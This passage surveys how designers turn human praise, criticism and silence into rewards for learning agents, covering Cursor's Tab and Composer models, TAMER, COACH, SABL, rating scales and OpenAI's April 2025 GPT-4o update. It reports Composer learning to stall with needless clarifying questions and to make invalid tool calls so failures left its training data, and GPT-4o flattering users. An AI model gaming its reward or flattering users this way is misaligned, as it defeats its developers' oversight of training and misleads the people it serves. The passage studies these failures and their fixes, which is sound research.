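A designer can use the formula in reverse, starting from the chance of approval at which the agent should begin to act. Cursor, which makes a code editor, has published an example. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and can show it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. The company treats acceptance as approval and rejection as disapproval, although the programmers are trying to write code, not to train the model.

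Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, suppose that the model should show a suggestion only if the chance of acceptance is at least 25%. An accepted suggestion then earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), which equals p − 0.25. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance gains 0.15 on average, and one with a 10% chance loses 0.15. For any other threshold t, the designer can set the reward to 1 − t for an accepted suggestion and −t for a rejected one.

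The usual alternative is a separate filter. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain cite a 2022 analysis of GitHub Copilot, another coding assistant. According to that analysis, Copilot used a small model with 11 inputs to score each suggestion and hid those that scored below 15%. Cursor's team guessed that the score estimated how likely the user was to accept the suggestion. They preferred to put the threshold into the reward, so that the Tab model would learn when to suggest nothing.

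The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If programmers gave both models the same number of opportunities, they would have accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and rejected fewer. This doesn't show that three to one was the best ratio. Cursor didn't publish a comparison with other values, and Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain say that the real reward also takes account of the size of a suggestion and the possibility of jumping to other places in the code.

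If inaction has a value of 0, an agent that can expect more criticism than praise gains by doing anything the reward function scores as inaction. Cursor wanted this from Tab, but it caused trouble with Composer, a model that edits files and runs commands to complete a programmer's request. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues described two cases in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026).

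Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made. During training, the model began to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky, since it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. The team wanted it to ask about ambiguous requests, but nothing in the reward stopped it from asking more and more, so without a fix the rate of editing would have fallen steeply. The team noticed the change through monitoring and altered the reward function.

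The team had also been discarding any example in which Composer made an invalid tool call (a malformed request to read a file or run a command). The model learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, which kept those failures out of the training data. The team fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples. In both cases, changing the ratio of praise to criticism would only have moved the point at which avoiding a task became worthwhile, so the designers had to change what counted as doing nothing.

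### Strong praise against weak praise

If a trainer can say both "ok" and "good", the designer must also choose how much more "good" is worth. Loftin and colleagues argued that without a clearly defined reward function, any choice is likely to be arbitrary and may get in the way of learning. If "ok" is worth +1, for example, "good" could be worth +3 or +17.

The number makes no difference to which action a fully trained TAMER agent prefers if each action always gets the same word, because only the order matters. It does matter when the responses vary. Suppose one action always gets "ok", worth +1, and another gets "good" with probability q and otherwise "bad", worth −1. If g is the value of "good", the riskier action earns more on average when

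q > 2 / (g + 1)

If "good" is worth +3, giving up a guaranteed "ok" for a riskier action makes sense only if that action has more than a 50% chance of earning "good". If "good" is worth +17, a chance of just over 11% is enough. By choosing the value, the designer decides how much risk is acceptable. The designer could instead ask trainers what odds they would accept and calculate the value from their answers.

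Loftin and colleagues argued that agents should treat human feedback as categories, not numbers. A learner that does this can still give "good" more weight than "ok". Suppose that, on a task with known answers, trainers are nine times as likely to say "good" after a right action as after a wrong one, and three times as likely to say "ok". By Bayes' rule, each "good" multiplies the odds that the action is right by nine and each "ok" by three, so one "good" counts as much as two "ok"s. This ratio comes from data, although it may not hold for other trainers or tasks. It also reflects how reliably each word indicates a right action, which may differ from how good the trainer thought the action was.

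MacGlashan and colleagues set the feedback values by hand when they tested COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. The trainer used a Nintendo Wii controller to give feedback of +1, +4 or −1. Every 33 milliseconds, the robot chose to drive forward or backward, turn in either direction, or stay still. It learned five behaviours involving a pink ball and a cylinder with an orange top.

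| Behaviour | What the robot had to do | COACH | TAMER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push–pull | Approach the ball when far from it and back away when near | Learned | Learned |
| Hide | Back away from the ball when near and turn away when far | Learned | Learned |
| Ball following | Drive to the ball | Learned | Learned |
| Alternate | Go back and forth between the ball and the cylinder | Learned | Failed |
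| Cylinder navigation | Drive to the cylinder | Learned | Failed |

With COACH, each behaviour took less than two minutes to train, including the time the trainer spent checking that it worked.

The +4 signal was larger than +1 and also applied to actions much further back in time, so in practice it rewarded everything the robot had recently been doing. MacGlashan and colleagues set the decay factor of COACH's eligibility trace to 0.95 for +1 and −1 but 0.9999 for +4. With steps of 33 milliseconds, an action loses half its weight in about 0.45 seconds at 0.95 and in almost four minutes at 0.9999. When the trainer gave +4, an action from a minute earlier still had 83% of its original weight. If we add up the weights of all the actions in a minute of training and multiply by the value of the signal, one +4 comes to more than 300 times as much as one +1.

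The trainer used this to teach cylinder navigation. After teaching the robot to follow the ball, they lured it to the cylinder with the ball. They then gave a reward of +4 to reinforce the whole sequence of turning towards the cylinder, approaching it and stopping. Afterwards, the robot drove to the cylinder without the ball. The trainer had no criticism that reached as far back, so four presses of −1 could match the size of a mistaken +4 but not how far back it reached.

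The only trainer was one of the paper's co-authors, who would have known far more about the algorithm than an ordinary user. MacGlashan and colleagues presented the results as qualitative and didn't report a version without the +4 signal or with a different value for it. The study shows that a skilled trainer can use such a scheme successfully, but it doesn't help a designer choose between 3, 4 and 17. The comparison with TAMER is similarly limited, because TAMER spread credit only over actions from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds earlier, so MacGlashan and colleagues expected it to fail when the trainer needed to reward a long sequence.

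They also set up a case in which a weaker reward made TAMER unlearn a correct behaviour. The robot had to stay still whenever the ball was present and drive forward if it saw only the cylinder. The trainer first taught it to stay still by giving many rapid rewards, which the system added up into a large value, and then taught it to drive forward when the cylinder was alone. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still. The trainer rewarded it once, and it drove forward. The weaker reward had lowered TAMER's prediction for staying still, as in the earlier example of Sophie and the eggs.

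MacGlashan and colleagues designed this case to expose a weakness in a rival algorithm, but the trainer's behaviour in it was ordinary, since people tend to give less feedback as an agent improves. With TAMER, a trainer who says "good" for an action and later says "ok" lowers the agent's estimate for that action, whether they meant that the agent had done worse or just saw less need for praise. Having more levels of praise gives the trainer more ways to do this by accident.

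Graded feedback is hard to avoid when people give it by speaking, because they naturally use words of different strength. In 2010, Tenorio-Gonzalez, Morales and Villaseñor-Pineda described a system that translated a user's spoken comments into extra rewards while a robot performed a task. The comments could be inconsistent, change over time and sometimes work against the goal. The researchers reported that the robot's learning would still converge as long as most of the extra rewards in each state were consistent with the goal. Even with fairly noisy feedback, the robot learned faster than it did with standard reinforcement learning.

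If the words have very different values, the total can be wrong even when most comments are correct. For example, three correct comments worth +1 each and one mistaken comment worth −4 add up to −1. A designer who widens the range of values therefore needs to be more confident that trainers, and the speech recognizer, will get the strongest words right.

### Human reward against other reward

Sophie's learner simply added the trainer's signal to the environment reward. A designer can instead multiply human reward by a weight, w, to give it more or less influence:

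r = environment reward + w × human reward

Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, explored this weight with TAMER+RL, an extension of TAMER. "MDP reward" is another name for environment reward. A person first trains a TAMER agent, producing a model that predicts their feedback. The predictions then guide SARSA(λ), a standard learner that resembles Q-learning but updates its estimates using the action the agent takes next instead of the best one available.

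Human feedback and environment reward complement each other. In Mountain Car, the environment reward was −1 for every step before the car reached the top. This defines success exactly but gives the agent little information about any single action. Human feedback gives information about each action almost immediately, but people make mistakes, get bored and often have low standards. In earlier experiments, TAMER agents learned much faster than agents that used only environment reward, but many of the latter eventually performed better.

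Knox and Stone therefore reduced the trainer's influence over time. In the version that added human reward to environment reward, they multiplied the weight w by 0.98 after every episode. It fell to half its starting value after 34 episodes, 13% after 100 and about 0.004% after 500, when the run ended. With a constant weight, the agent would keep maximizing a mixture of the two rewards, and the best policy for that mixture may not be the best for the task.

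Suppose the model predicts an average human reward of +0.5 a step while the car rocks back and forth, and w starts at 10. Each step then earns 10 × 0.5 − 1 = 4 points, so the agent does best by never reaching the top. After 80 episodes, w falls below 2 and each extra step lowers the agent's score again. A fading weight lets the agent escape this kind of loop, although it may waste many episodes first.

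Knox and Stone compared eight ways of using the trainer's model. For methods that needed a weight or other setting, they tried several values and reported the best. They ran each method with models from two trainers, one typical and one who had produced the best-performing TAMER agent in a group of 19. Four methods beat SARSA(λ) alone both over all 500 episodes and over the last 100.

| Method | How the agent uses the predicted human reward | Influence over time |
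|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | Adds it to environment reward | Falls |
| Q augmentation | Adds it to action values when choosing actions and when learning | Constant |
| Action biasing | Adds it to action values only when choosing actions | Falls |
| Control sharing | Lets the TAMER model choose some of the actions | Falls |

None of the four less successful methods used a weight that decreased over time. One used the predictions to set the agent's initial action values, and another added the TAMER agent's preferred action as an extra option. This pattern supports reducing the weight, but not conclusively, because the methods also differed in other ways.

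Nearly all the methods also worked better when the agent's starting estimates were low. When the estimates started high, guiding the agent towards good actions made those actions look worse than the ones it hadn't tried.

Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, tested the four successful methods on Mountain Car and Cart Pole over a range of weights. In Cart Pole, the agent moves a cart to keep a pole balanced and earns +1 for each step the pole stays up. Action biasing and control sharing performed best on both tasks and were the least sensitive to a poor choice of weight. On Cart Pole, reward shaping made no significant difference even at its best weight.

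Knox and Stone concluded that human feedback should guide which actions the agent tries, without changing what it learns from environment reward. Suppose the agent estimates that pushing left is worth −100 and pushing right −95, and its model predicts human reward of +1 for left and −1 for right. With a weight of 10, action biasing adds 10 times the predicted human reward to each estimate when the agent chooses an action. The scores become −90 and −105, so the agent pushes left. Once the weight falls below 2.5, it pushes right. If the trainer was wrong to favor left, the agent makes a poor choice at the higher weight but still learns from the actual environment reward. Reward shaping would have included the trainer's mistake in the agent's estimates, and the agent would have had to unlearn it.

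The example also shows why no single weight suits every task, since the weight has to make up for the difference in scale between human reward and action values. In these experiments, the predicted human reward was usually between −2 and 2, while the values in Mountain Car could be around −100. For a later test, Knox and Stone set the maximum weight for action biasing at 100 in Mountain Car and 200 in Cart Pole. For control sharing, they used 2 in Mountain Car and 1 in Cart Pole. The weight in control sharing is the probability that the TAMER model chooses the action, and anything above 1 counts as certainty.

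In that test, the trainer could step in at any time while the agent was learning from environment reward. A weight that only falls is unsuitable here, because a trainer who arrives late would have almost no influence. Knox and Stone made the weight depend on how recently the trainer had been active in similar situations:

w = c (e · f) / (sum of f)

The list f gives each feature of the current situation a value from 0 to 1. The list e records, also from 0 to 1, how recently the trainer was active when each feature was present, and c is the maximum weight. The product e · f multiplies each feature's value by its entry in e and adds up the results. If c is 100 and the current situation overlaps heavily with recent training, the weight might be 90. In a part of the task where the trainer hasn't been active, it might be 5. During training, the entry in e for a fully present feature rises by 0.2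 a step until it reaches 1. When the trainer stops, every entry fades, and environment reward gradually takes over.

Action biasing and control sharing both outperformed SARSA(λ) on the two tasks, whether training began at the start or after 20 to 25 episodes. Even the weakest combination earned almost twice as much reward as SARSA(λ) alone. But each condition had only three runs, too few for statistical significance, and the trainer was one of the authors.

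### When no reward is reliable

Fading out human reward makes sense if the environment reward defines the task, but a developer training a chatbot has no such reward. The weight given to users' approval became a practical problem for OpenAI in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI completed the release on April 25 and began to withdraw it three days later.

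OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and that the signals' relative weights shape the model's behaviour. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which are more like a trainer's two buttons than like the comparisons developers usually collect. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

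Even a modest weight can have this effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a frank answer scores 0.8 on the primary reward and 0.4 on predicted thumbs ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the primary reward has a weight of 1 and the ratings have a weight of w, the flattering answer wins when 0.5w > 0.2, or w > 0.4. At a weight of 0.3, the frank answer still wins. But if another change to training narrows the gap in primary reward from 0.2 to 0.1, the threshold falls to 0.2, and the flattering answer wins at the same weight of 0.3.

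This fits OpenAI's statement that each change had looked beneficial on its own but that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. The other changes concerned the model's use of memory and more recent data. OpenAI called this an early assessment, and it didn't publish the reward weights or the results of training without the thumbs reward. The account is therefore good evidence that the company considered the weighting a cause, but it doesn't show how much the ratings contributed. A few days earlier, in the shorter *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had said that it focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term user satisfaction a heavy weight instead.

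OpenAI's checks before the release didn't reveal the problem clearly enough for the company to stop the release. It tried the model on a small number of users and judged the result partly by thumbs ratings. A model trained to earn good ratings would probably do well on that measure even if the ratings rewarded flattery. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy, and the company went ahead because users seemed to like the model. It later said it would add such a test and allow concerns about behaviour to block a release even when the user data looked good.

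## How do people use praise, punishment and silence?

In user studies, people tend to praise an agent more than they criticise it. They sometimes use praise to hint at the next step, and their silence often follows a pattern. They also judge the agent against its own past behaviour, so they may criticise a step late in a session that they praised earlier. Few of them train in the way that suits a symmetric scheme, which is to praise and criticise equally readily, comment only on what the agent has just done and mean nothing by staying silent.

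### What Sophie's trainers did

Thomaz and colleagues built Sophie's Kitchen to study how people teach a reinforcement learning agent, Sophie. She stands in the middle of a kitchen, with a shelf, a table and an oven around her. She can turn left or right, pick up or put down an object, or use one object on another. To bake a cake, she has to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them with a spoon, transfer the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. The researchers told trainers they could send feedback but not instructions. They paid each trainer between $5 and $10, depending on how much of the task Sophie could do alone after training.

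On average, 69.8% of a trainer's signals were positive. This bias was already there in the first quarter of the session, which counts against the researchers' first suspicion that it arose because Sophie earned more praise as she improved.

Thomaz and colleagues suggested two other explanations. Trainers may have treated Sophie as a social partner who needed encouragement, and several said in interviews that they expected her to learn better from positive feedback. Or they may have given up on criticism because Sophie showed no immediate reaction to it, which is why the researchers planned the version that undoes her last action. The first study didn't vary either factor, so it can't show how much each contributed. The first explanation has some later support. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (2015), cite work by Thomaz and Breazeal in which people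 were less likely to use the feedback channel for encouragement when they had a separate button for it.

A high share of praise doesn't necessarily mean that trainers were lenient. Suppose half of Sophie's actions are right, and a strict trainer praises 90% of the right ones, criticises 40% of the wrong ones and never praises a mistake. Then 45% of all actions receive praise and 20% receive criticism, so 69% of the signals are positive. A lenient trainer who praises some mistakes could produce the same percentage.

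Trainers used some positive signals to suggest what Sophie should do next, rather than to praise what she had done. A trainer could click on an object to make a message about that object. Sophie's learning algorithm didn't use the choice of object, but the researchers recorded it to find out what trainers meant. They looked at messages about the bowl or the tray while it sat empty on the shelf in front of Sophie. A reward at that point could only be a suggestion to use the object next, and 15 of the 18 trainers gave one. For eight trainers, fewer than half of their object messages were about the object Sophie had last used.

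Anticipatory reward, which trainers give to suggest an agent's next action, reinforces its previous action instead. Suppose Sophie has just put down the spoon, and the trainer sends a +1 reward about the bowl to suggest picking it up. Q-learning credits the reward to putting down the spoon, not to picking up the bowl. Making praise worth more or less would change the size of this error, but Q-learning would still credit the wrong action.

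### The same step, judged differently

Feedback also depends on the agent's earlier behavior. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this by asking people on Mechanical Turk to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. After each step, the trainer set a slider between −50 and 50. Its labels ranged from a mild electric shock to treats, with "Do Nothing" at 0.

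Each dog made three trips, all programmed in advance. On the first two, a "bad" dog walked straight through the green squares, an "alright" dog took a detour around them, and a "good" dog took the shortest permitted route. On the third trip, every dog took the detour. The table shows how people responded to its first step, which was the same for all the dogs.

| Behaviour on the first two trips | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
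|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

The "bad" group differed significantly from each of the others (p < 0.01), which didn't differ significantly from each other. People tended to praise the detour when it was an improvement and to criticise it otherwise. Responses varied a lot within each group, with standard deviations of more than 20 points. The researchers had told participants whether their dog was bad, alright or good, so the label may have influenced their responses as well as the dog's behaviour did.

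This only partly supports the idea behind COACH. If feedback matched an action's advantage exactly, the "alright" dogs would have scored about 0 for the detour, because they always took it. Instead, people clearly criticised them. People may have been comparing the dog's route with the ideal one as well as with its past behaviour.

If praise and criticism have fixed values, the agent gets contradictory data when the trainer's standard changes. Suppose a trainer praises a dog three times for taking a detour while it still performs badly, then criticises it three times for the same detour once it knows a better route. In Policy Shaping, the six labels cancel out and the probability that the detour is right returns to 50%. With a step size of 0.3, TAMER's prediction of the trainer's feedback rises from 0 to 0.66 after the praise, is still positive at 0.16 after the first criticism, and ends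 at −0.43. COACH makes the detour less likely from the first criticism onwards. Giving criticism a larger value would speed up TAMER's reversal, but it wouldn't indicate that the trainer's standard had changed.

MacGlashan and colleagues consider it useful for a trainer to praise each improvement and then withdraw the praise, because this can lead an agent step by step towards behaviour it has never shown.

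### Feedback as a message

Rewarding a mediocre step and later punishing it makes sense as a comment on the learner's progress, but makes little sense if the reward is something for the learner to maximize. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), Ho, Cushman and colleagues tested which description better fits human trainers. Trainers who expect the learner to collect as much reward as possible should avoid creating loops of actions that earn a positive total reward. Such loops do no harm if trainers expect the learner to work out which actions the trainer considers right.

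The task was to teach a dog to walk along a path to a house without entering the garden. The grid had nine squares, and the correct route was up, up, right, right. In the first experiment, 39 people each saw 24 dogs take one step. Together, the steps covered every possible move. People responded on a slider that ran from a shock (−1) through scolding (−0.5), nothing (0) and praise (+0.5) to treats (+1).

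A dog could walk partway along the path, return to the start through the garden, and repeat the circuit. The average feedback for that six-step loop added up to +1.20. When asked what a dog would prefer, 35 of the 39 participants said it would rather have two scoldings followed by four praises than nothing. Their own answers to such questions implied that 36 of the 39 had created at least one loop that a dog would want to repeat.

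In a second version with 80 people, one group's slider gave only physical consequences, such as a biscuit or a tap, and the other group's gave only spoken praise and scolding. The two groups created loops about equally often (36 of 40 and 35 of 40), so people seem to use physical rewards in much the same way as spoken praise.

In *Social is special*, Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) report that in some of the group's experiments, the dogs learned from the feedback and began to walk back along the path to collect more reward. People kept rewarding them in a way that allowed this. That makes it less likely that people simply failed to notice the loops, but they may have seen the problem and been unable to work out how to fix it.

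The first experiment also helps explain Sophie's positive feedback. When people had to respond to every possible step on a scale the researchers had described as balanced, their average response was −0.03, not significantly different from 0. So people don't always score behaviour generously. Sophie's trainers chose when to respond, and they may have praised good actions while letting many bad ones pass. The two tasks also differed in other ways, though, since one involved a dog that might receive a shock and the other a cook who saw a red box.

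People also disagreed about what deserved praise. When Ho and colleagues grouped the 39 people by their responses, 15 had rewarded correct steps and punished wrong ones. Another 16 had rewarded any step onto the path, even one leading away from the house. The remaining eight fell into smaller groups. Eleven of the 16 had mentioned the house when describing the goal, so misunderstanding the task doesn't explain the difference. If a dog turned back along the path, one trainer would praise it and another would scold it, and no fixed value for praise can fit both trainers.

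In the next experiments, each person trained a single dog over several simulated days. The dog's behaviour was again programmed in advance and improved whatever the trainer did. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) reports that 24 of 37 people still gave the six-step loop a positive total on the eighth day. Rewards for correct steps had fallen by then, as if some trainers were weaning the dog off them. In a longer version with 41 people, the dog behaved perfectly for seven days before walking the loop. The loop's average total was then 0.19, not significantly different from 0, but people still gave about 0.43 for a correct step along the path.

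Neither hypothesis fully explains this. A trainer who only wanted to mark right actions would have no reason to reduce the reward for them, and one who wanted to remove the loops would have reduced it faster or punished backtracking more. Ho and colleagues suggest that trainers also consider what the learner already knows.

In *Social is special*, Ho and colleagues argue that learners should treat feedback as information about an action's value, meaning the future reward it leads to. Suppose a father praises his daughter for sharing her toys. If she shares only to earn praise, she has no reason to continue when he leaves the room, but she can carry on if she takes the praise as a sign that sharing leads to something good. Consistent with this, Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) found in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* that people expect harmless punishments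 that send a message to work as well as harmful ones.

### What silence is worth

A trainer can also communicate by not responding. Many dog trainers give treats for good behaviour and rarely punish, so a dog that gets no treat can conclude that it did something wrong. If a trainer only punishes, the dog can conclude from silence that it did something right. In *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015) classified trainers by whether they responded to more than half of right actions and whether they responded to more than half of wrong ones.

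| Strategy | Usual response to a right action | Usual response to a wrong action | Volunteer sessions | Mechanical Turk sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Praise | Criticism | 93 | 446 |
| Reward-focused | Praise | Silence | 125 | 59 |
| Punishment-focused | Silence | Criticism | 6 | 4 |
| Inactive | Silence | Silence | 3 | 10 |

In most of these sessions, the trainer taught a cartoon dog to chase away rats. Reward-focused training made up 55% of the volunteer sessions but only 11% of the Mechanical Turk sessions. The researchers recruited some of the volunteers from dog-training communities, and in the first volunteer study, people with more dog-training experience were more likely to be reward-focused. The Mechanical Turk workers earned a bonus if the agent learned well, and the counts leave out sessions in which it got less than half the task right. Designers therefore can't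 use these figures to predict which strategy a new group of users will follow, except that few people in either group relied mainly on punishment.

The agent's appearance made little difference to people's training strategies. Some of the Mechanical Turk workers trained a robot, a snake or an arrow instead of a dog, but strategies did not differ significantly between the dog and the robot or between the snake and the arrow.

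Loftin and colleagues used these strategies in an algorithm called SABL (strategy-aware Bayesian learning). It assumes that the trainer judges each action right or wrong, with some chance of error, and then decides whether to respond. Suppose the trainer misjudges 5% of actions, and stays silent after 10% of those they consider right and 90% of those they consider wrong. The chance of silence after an action that really is right is then

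0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.14

By the same reasoning, the chance of silence after a wrong action is 0.86. If an action is equally likely to be right or wrong beforehand, silence lowers the chance that it was right to 14%. For a punishment-focused trainer with the opposite habits, silence would raise that chance to 86%. For a balanced trainer who is silent 10% of the time after right and wrong actions alike, the chance would stay at 50%. Praise raises the chance to 95% whatever the trainer's strategy.

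This model can supply the missing value for silence on a scale where praise is +1 and criticism is −1. Each signal multiplies the odds, so the logarithms of the multipliers add. Praise multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.05, or 19, whose natural logarithm is about 2.94. The reward-focused trainer's silence multiplies them by 0.14/0.86, whose natural logarithm is about −1.82. This silence is therefore worth −1.82/2.94, or about −0.62. A punishment-focused trainer's silence is worth about +0.62, and a balanced trainer's is worth 0.

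SABL needs to know the trainer's strategy in advance. A second version, I-SABL (inferring SABL), estimates it during training. Explicit feedback shows the agent the right action in some situations, and the agent can check how often silence followed right and wrong actions there. It can then interpret silence elsewhere. In simplified form, I-SABL picks the action with the highest score:

score = m − n + vk

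Here m, n and k are the numbers of times the trainer has responded to the action in that situation with praise, criticism and silence, respectively. The value of silence, v, is an average over all possible strategies, weighted by how well each fits the feedback so far. The agent recalculates v as the session goes on.

### Testing the readings of silence

Loftin and colleagues compared SABL with two learners that averaged +1 for praise and −1 for criticism. One ignored silence, as TAMER does, and the other counted it as 0 in the average. The dog learned the task perfectly in 53% of sessions with SABL, 17% with the learner that ignored silence and 19% with the learner that counted it as 0. SABL was significantly better than both (p < 0.01).

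SABL's advantage must have come from how it used explicit feedback, because in this study it assumed a balanced trainer, which made silence uninformative. The two averaging learners performed about equally well, so scoring silence as 0 made little difference compared with ignoring it.

A second study did test the interpretation of silence, by comparing I-SABL with the same version of SABL. I-SABL learned the task perfectly in 50% of sessions and SABL in 23% (p < 0.01). I-SABL was no faster at getting half or three quarters of the task right, probably because it first needs enough explicit feedback to identify the trainer's strategy. Only 26 people completed a session, and most were reward-focused, which favours an algorithm that learns from silence. Loftin and colleagues didn't compare I-SABL with the learner that scored silence as 0.

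They also measured how much misreading silence harms learning, using a simulated trainer in a 15-by-15 grid with 192 possible tasks. The table shows the average number of steps before the agent identified the right task. "Failed" means the agent couldn't learn the task in most runs.

| Simulated trainer | I-SABL | SABL ignoring silence | SABL reading silence as criticism | SABL reading silence as approval |
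|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 44 | 47 | 67 | 66 |
| Reward-focused | 69 | 153 | 65 | Failed |
| Punishment-focused | 76 | 191 | Failed | 51 |

The agent took more than twice as long to learn from the two one-sided trainers when it ignored silence. When it misinterpreted silence, it usually didn't learn at all. I-SABL came close to the best result in most cases, but the simulated trainers followed the feedback model that the algorithm assumes, and real trainers are less regular.

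Cederborg and colleagues reached a different conclusion about what silence means. They asked 26 people to judge recorded games of Pac-Man, pressing one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. On average, they gave no response to 30% of the actions. The researchers then trained an agent on this feedback and the game's own score, using the Policy Shaping algorithm.

Each person first judged two videos without any instructions about silence. The researchers then told half the people that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it hadn't made a mistake, and the other half that it would take silence to mean it could have done better. Everyone then judged mirror images of the same two videos, which kept the actions equivalent but made people less likely to recognise them.

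On one of the two boards, the agent averaged 413 points over 1,000 games with feedback from the uninstructed session. It averaged 410 with feedback from people told that silence meant criticism, 371 with feedback from people told that it meant approval, and 354 with no feedback. The ranking was the same on the second board. One possible reason is that people who could let acceptable actions pass without comment gave fewer useful labels.

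Cederborg and colleagues then varied how the agent interpreted silence. The agent learned better from people who had been given no instructions about silence when it treated their silence as approval. Treating silence as approval worked better than treating it as criticism even when people had been told that silence would count as criticism.

This doesn't prove that people mean approval when they say nothing. The researchers also tried labelling every action in the videos "good", which worked significantly better than labelling every one "bad". The recorded games were much better than random play, so an agent could benefit from copying them whatever the trainer thought. Treating the unlabelled actions as good encouraged this copying.

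The quality of the agent's play may also explain why the two groups of researchers disagree. Suppose 90% of the actions in a video are right, and the trainer is reward-focused and, as in the earlier example, stays silent after 14% of right actions and 86% of wrong ones. Silence then follows a right action in 0.9 × 0.14 = 12.6% of all cases and a wrong one in 0.1 × 0.86 = 8.6%. Silence therefore lowers the probability that an action is right from 90% to 59%, so the action is still more likely to be right than wrong. If the agent were right only half the time, the same silence would lower the probability to 14%.

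### When trainers change their habits

The meaning of silence can also change within a session, which I-SABL's model doesn't allow for. In their first volunteer study, Loftin and colleagues found that people used the same strategy in both halves of about 85% of sessions. In another 7%, they moved from reward-focused to balanced training, perhaps because they began to punish occasional mistakes once the dog knew the task. One participant ignored mistakes throughout but rewarded correct responses only at random as the dog improved. The participant's silence meant a mistake at first, but later it could also follow a correct response.

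People often give less feedback as an agent improves, though not always. *How Humans Teach Agents*, a 2012 study by Knox, Glass and others cited by Loftin and colleagues, found that people can reduce their feedback over time and increase it again when the agent makes mistakes. It made little difference whether people thought they were teaching an agent that could learn or judging a fixed performance. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that a falling rate could reflect tiredness as well as the agent's progress.

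In Sophie's Kitchen, feedback rose over the first three quarters of the session, to about one signal per action or more for many trainers. Thomaz and colleagues had expected it to decline. In interviews, people said they gave more feedback once they realised it was working. They also said Sophie improved in sudden jumps, so they may have had no clear point at which to stop.

If trainers stop praising an action because the agent has mastered it, scoring silence as 0 can undo what the agent has learned. An action that gets +1 once and then silence nine times averages 0.1. Another action that gets +1 by mistake and then silence once averages 0.5, so the agent would switch to it. Ignoring silence keeps the first action's average at +1, but the mistaken praise also counts in full, so the two actions tie.

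## Is a scale of values better than two buttons?

A trainer with two buttons can convey at most one bit of information per press. A scale from 0 to 10 has eleven values and can convey up to about 3.5 bits, so the trainer can show that one action was better than another even if both were good. A slip also matters less on a scale, because clicking 8 instead of 7 is a small error, whereas pressing the wrong button turns praise into criticism. But people use scales inconsistently, and the system has to decide where "bad" ends and "good" begins. COACH's trainer avoided that problem by using only three fixed values.

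Suppose a trainer rates everything Sophie does between 6 and 9. If the designer subtracts the midpoint of the scale, 5, the ratings become +1 to +4, so even the lowest counts as praise. A TAMER agent whose predictions all start at 0 will then keep repeating the first action the trainer rates. If the system instead reduces the ratings to "good" and "bad", they all become "good" and the difference between a 6 and a 9 is lost.

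The trainer's own average is a better dividing line, at least at first. If Sophie does about as many things wrong as right, an average of 7.5 separates the 6s and 7s from the 8s and 9s. But once she does nearly everything right, the average of recent ratings rises towards 8.5, and the system starts to treat an 8 as criticism.

### The same clips, rated twice

*From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”* (Yu, Aronson and colleagues, 2023) compared the two formats on a simple task. A humanoid robot had to move its gripper to a green button and press it, travelling four or five centimetres at a time. The researchers recruited 90 people on Mechanical Turk to judge video clips of single moves. Half clicked "good" or "bad", and the other half chose a number from 0 to 10. The scale had no negative numbers, because a minus sign would have shown people where to divide good moves from bad.

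Each participant judged 200 three-second clips, taken from three successful attempts and three failures by a partly trained robot. The last 100 clips were identical to the first 100, but the researchers didn't tell them this. Three robotics experts who tried the study beforehand didn't notice the repetition. If someone rated a clip differently the second time, it was therefore because their judgement had changed, not the robot's behaviour.

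The table shows how often people agreed with themselves. The last column gives the agreement we would expect from random answers spread evenly over the available values.

| Format | Ratings count as the same if they are | Observed agreement | Random agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good or bad | Identical | 76.3% | 50% |
| 0 to 10 | Identical | 25.2% | 9% |
| 0 to 10 | No more than 1 apart | 58.2% | 26% |
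| 0 to 10 | No more than 2 apart | 77.7% | 40% |

When ratings within two points of each other counted as agreeing, people were about as consistent on the scale as with two buttons (p = 0.775). Random ratings would agree less often under this rule than random button presses, so the tolerance alone doesn't explain the result. But real ratings cluster, which makes chance agreement more likely. A two-point change can also reverse the meaning of a rating if it goes from 4 to 6.

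People also changed their standards between the two halves. After correcting for the number of tests, Yu and colleagues found a significant change in 27 of the 45 people who used the scale and 15 of the 45 who used buttons. More than half of all participants became more generous. People differed from one another even more. On average, a person using the scale gave significantly different feedback from 84.4% of the others in that group, compared with 58.1% for a person using buttons. Part of that gap may arise because the test has more chances to detect a difference with eleven values than with two.

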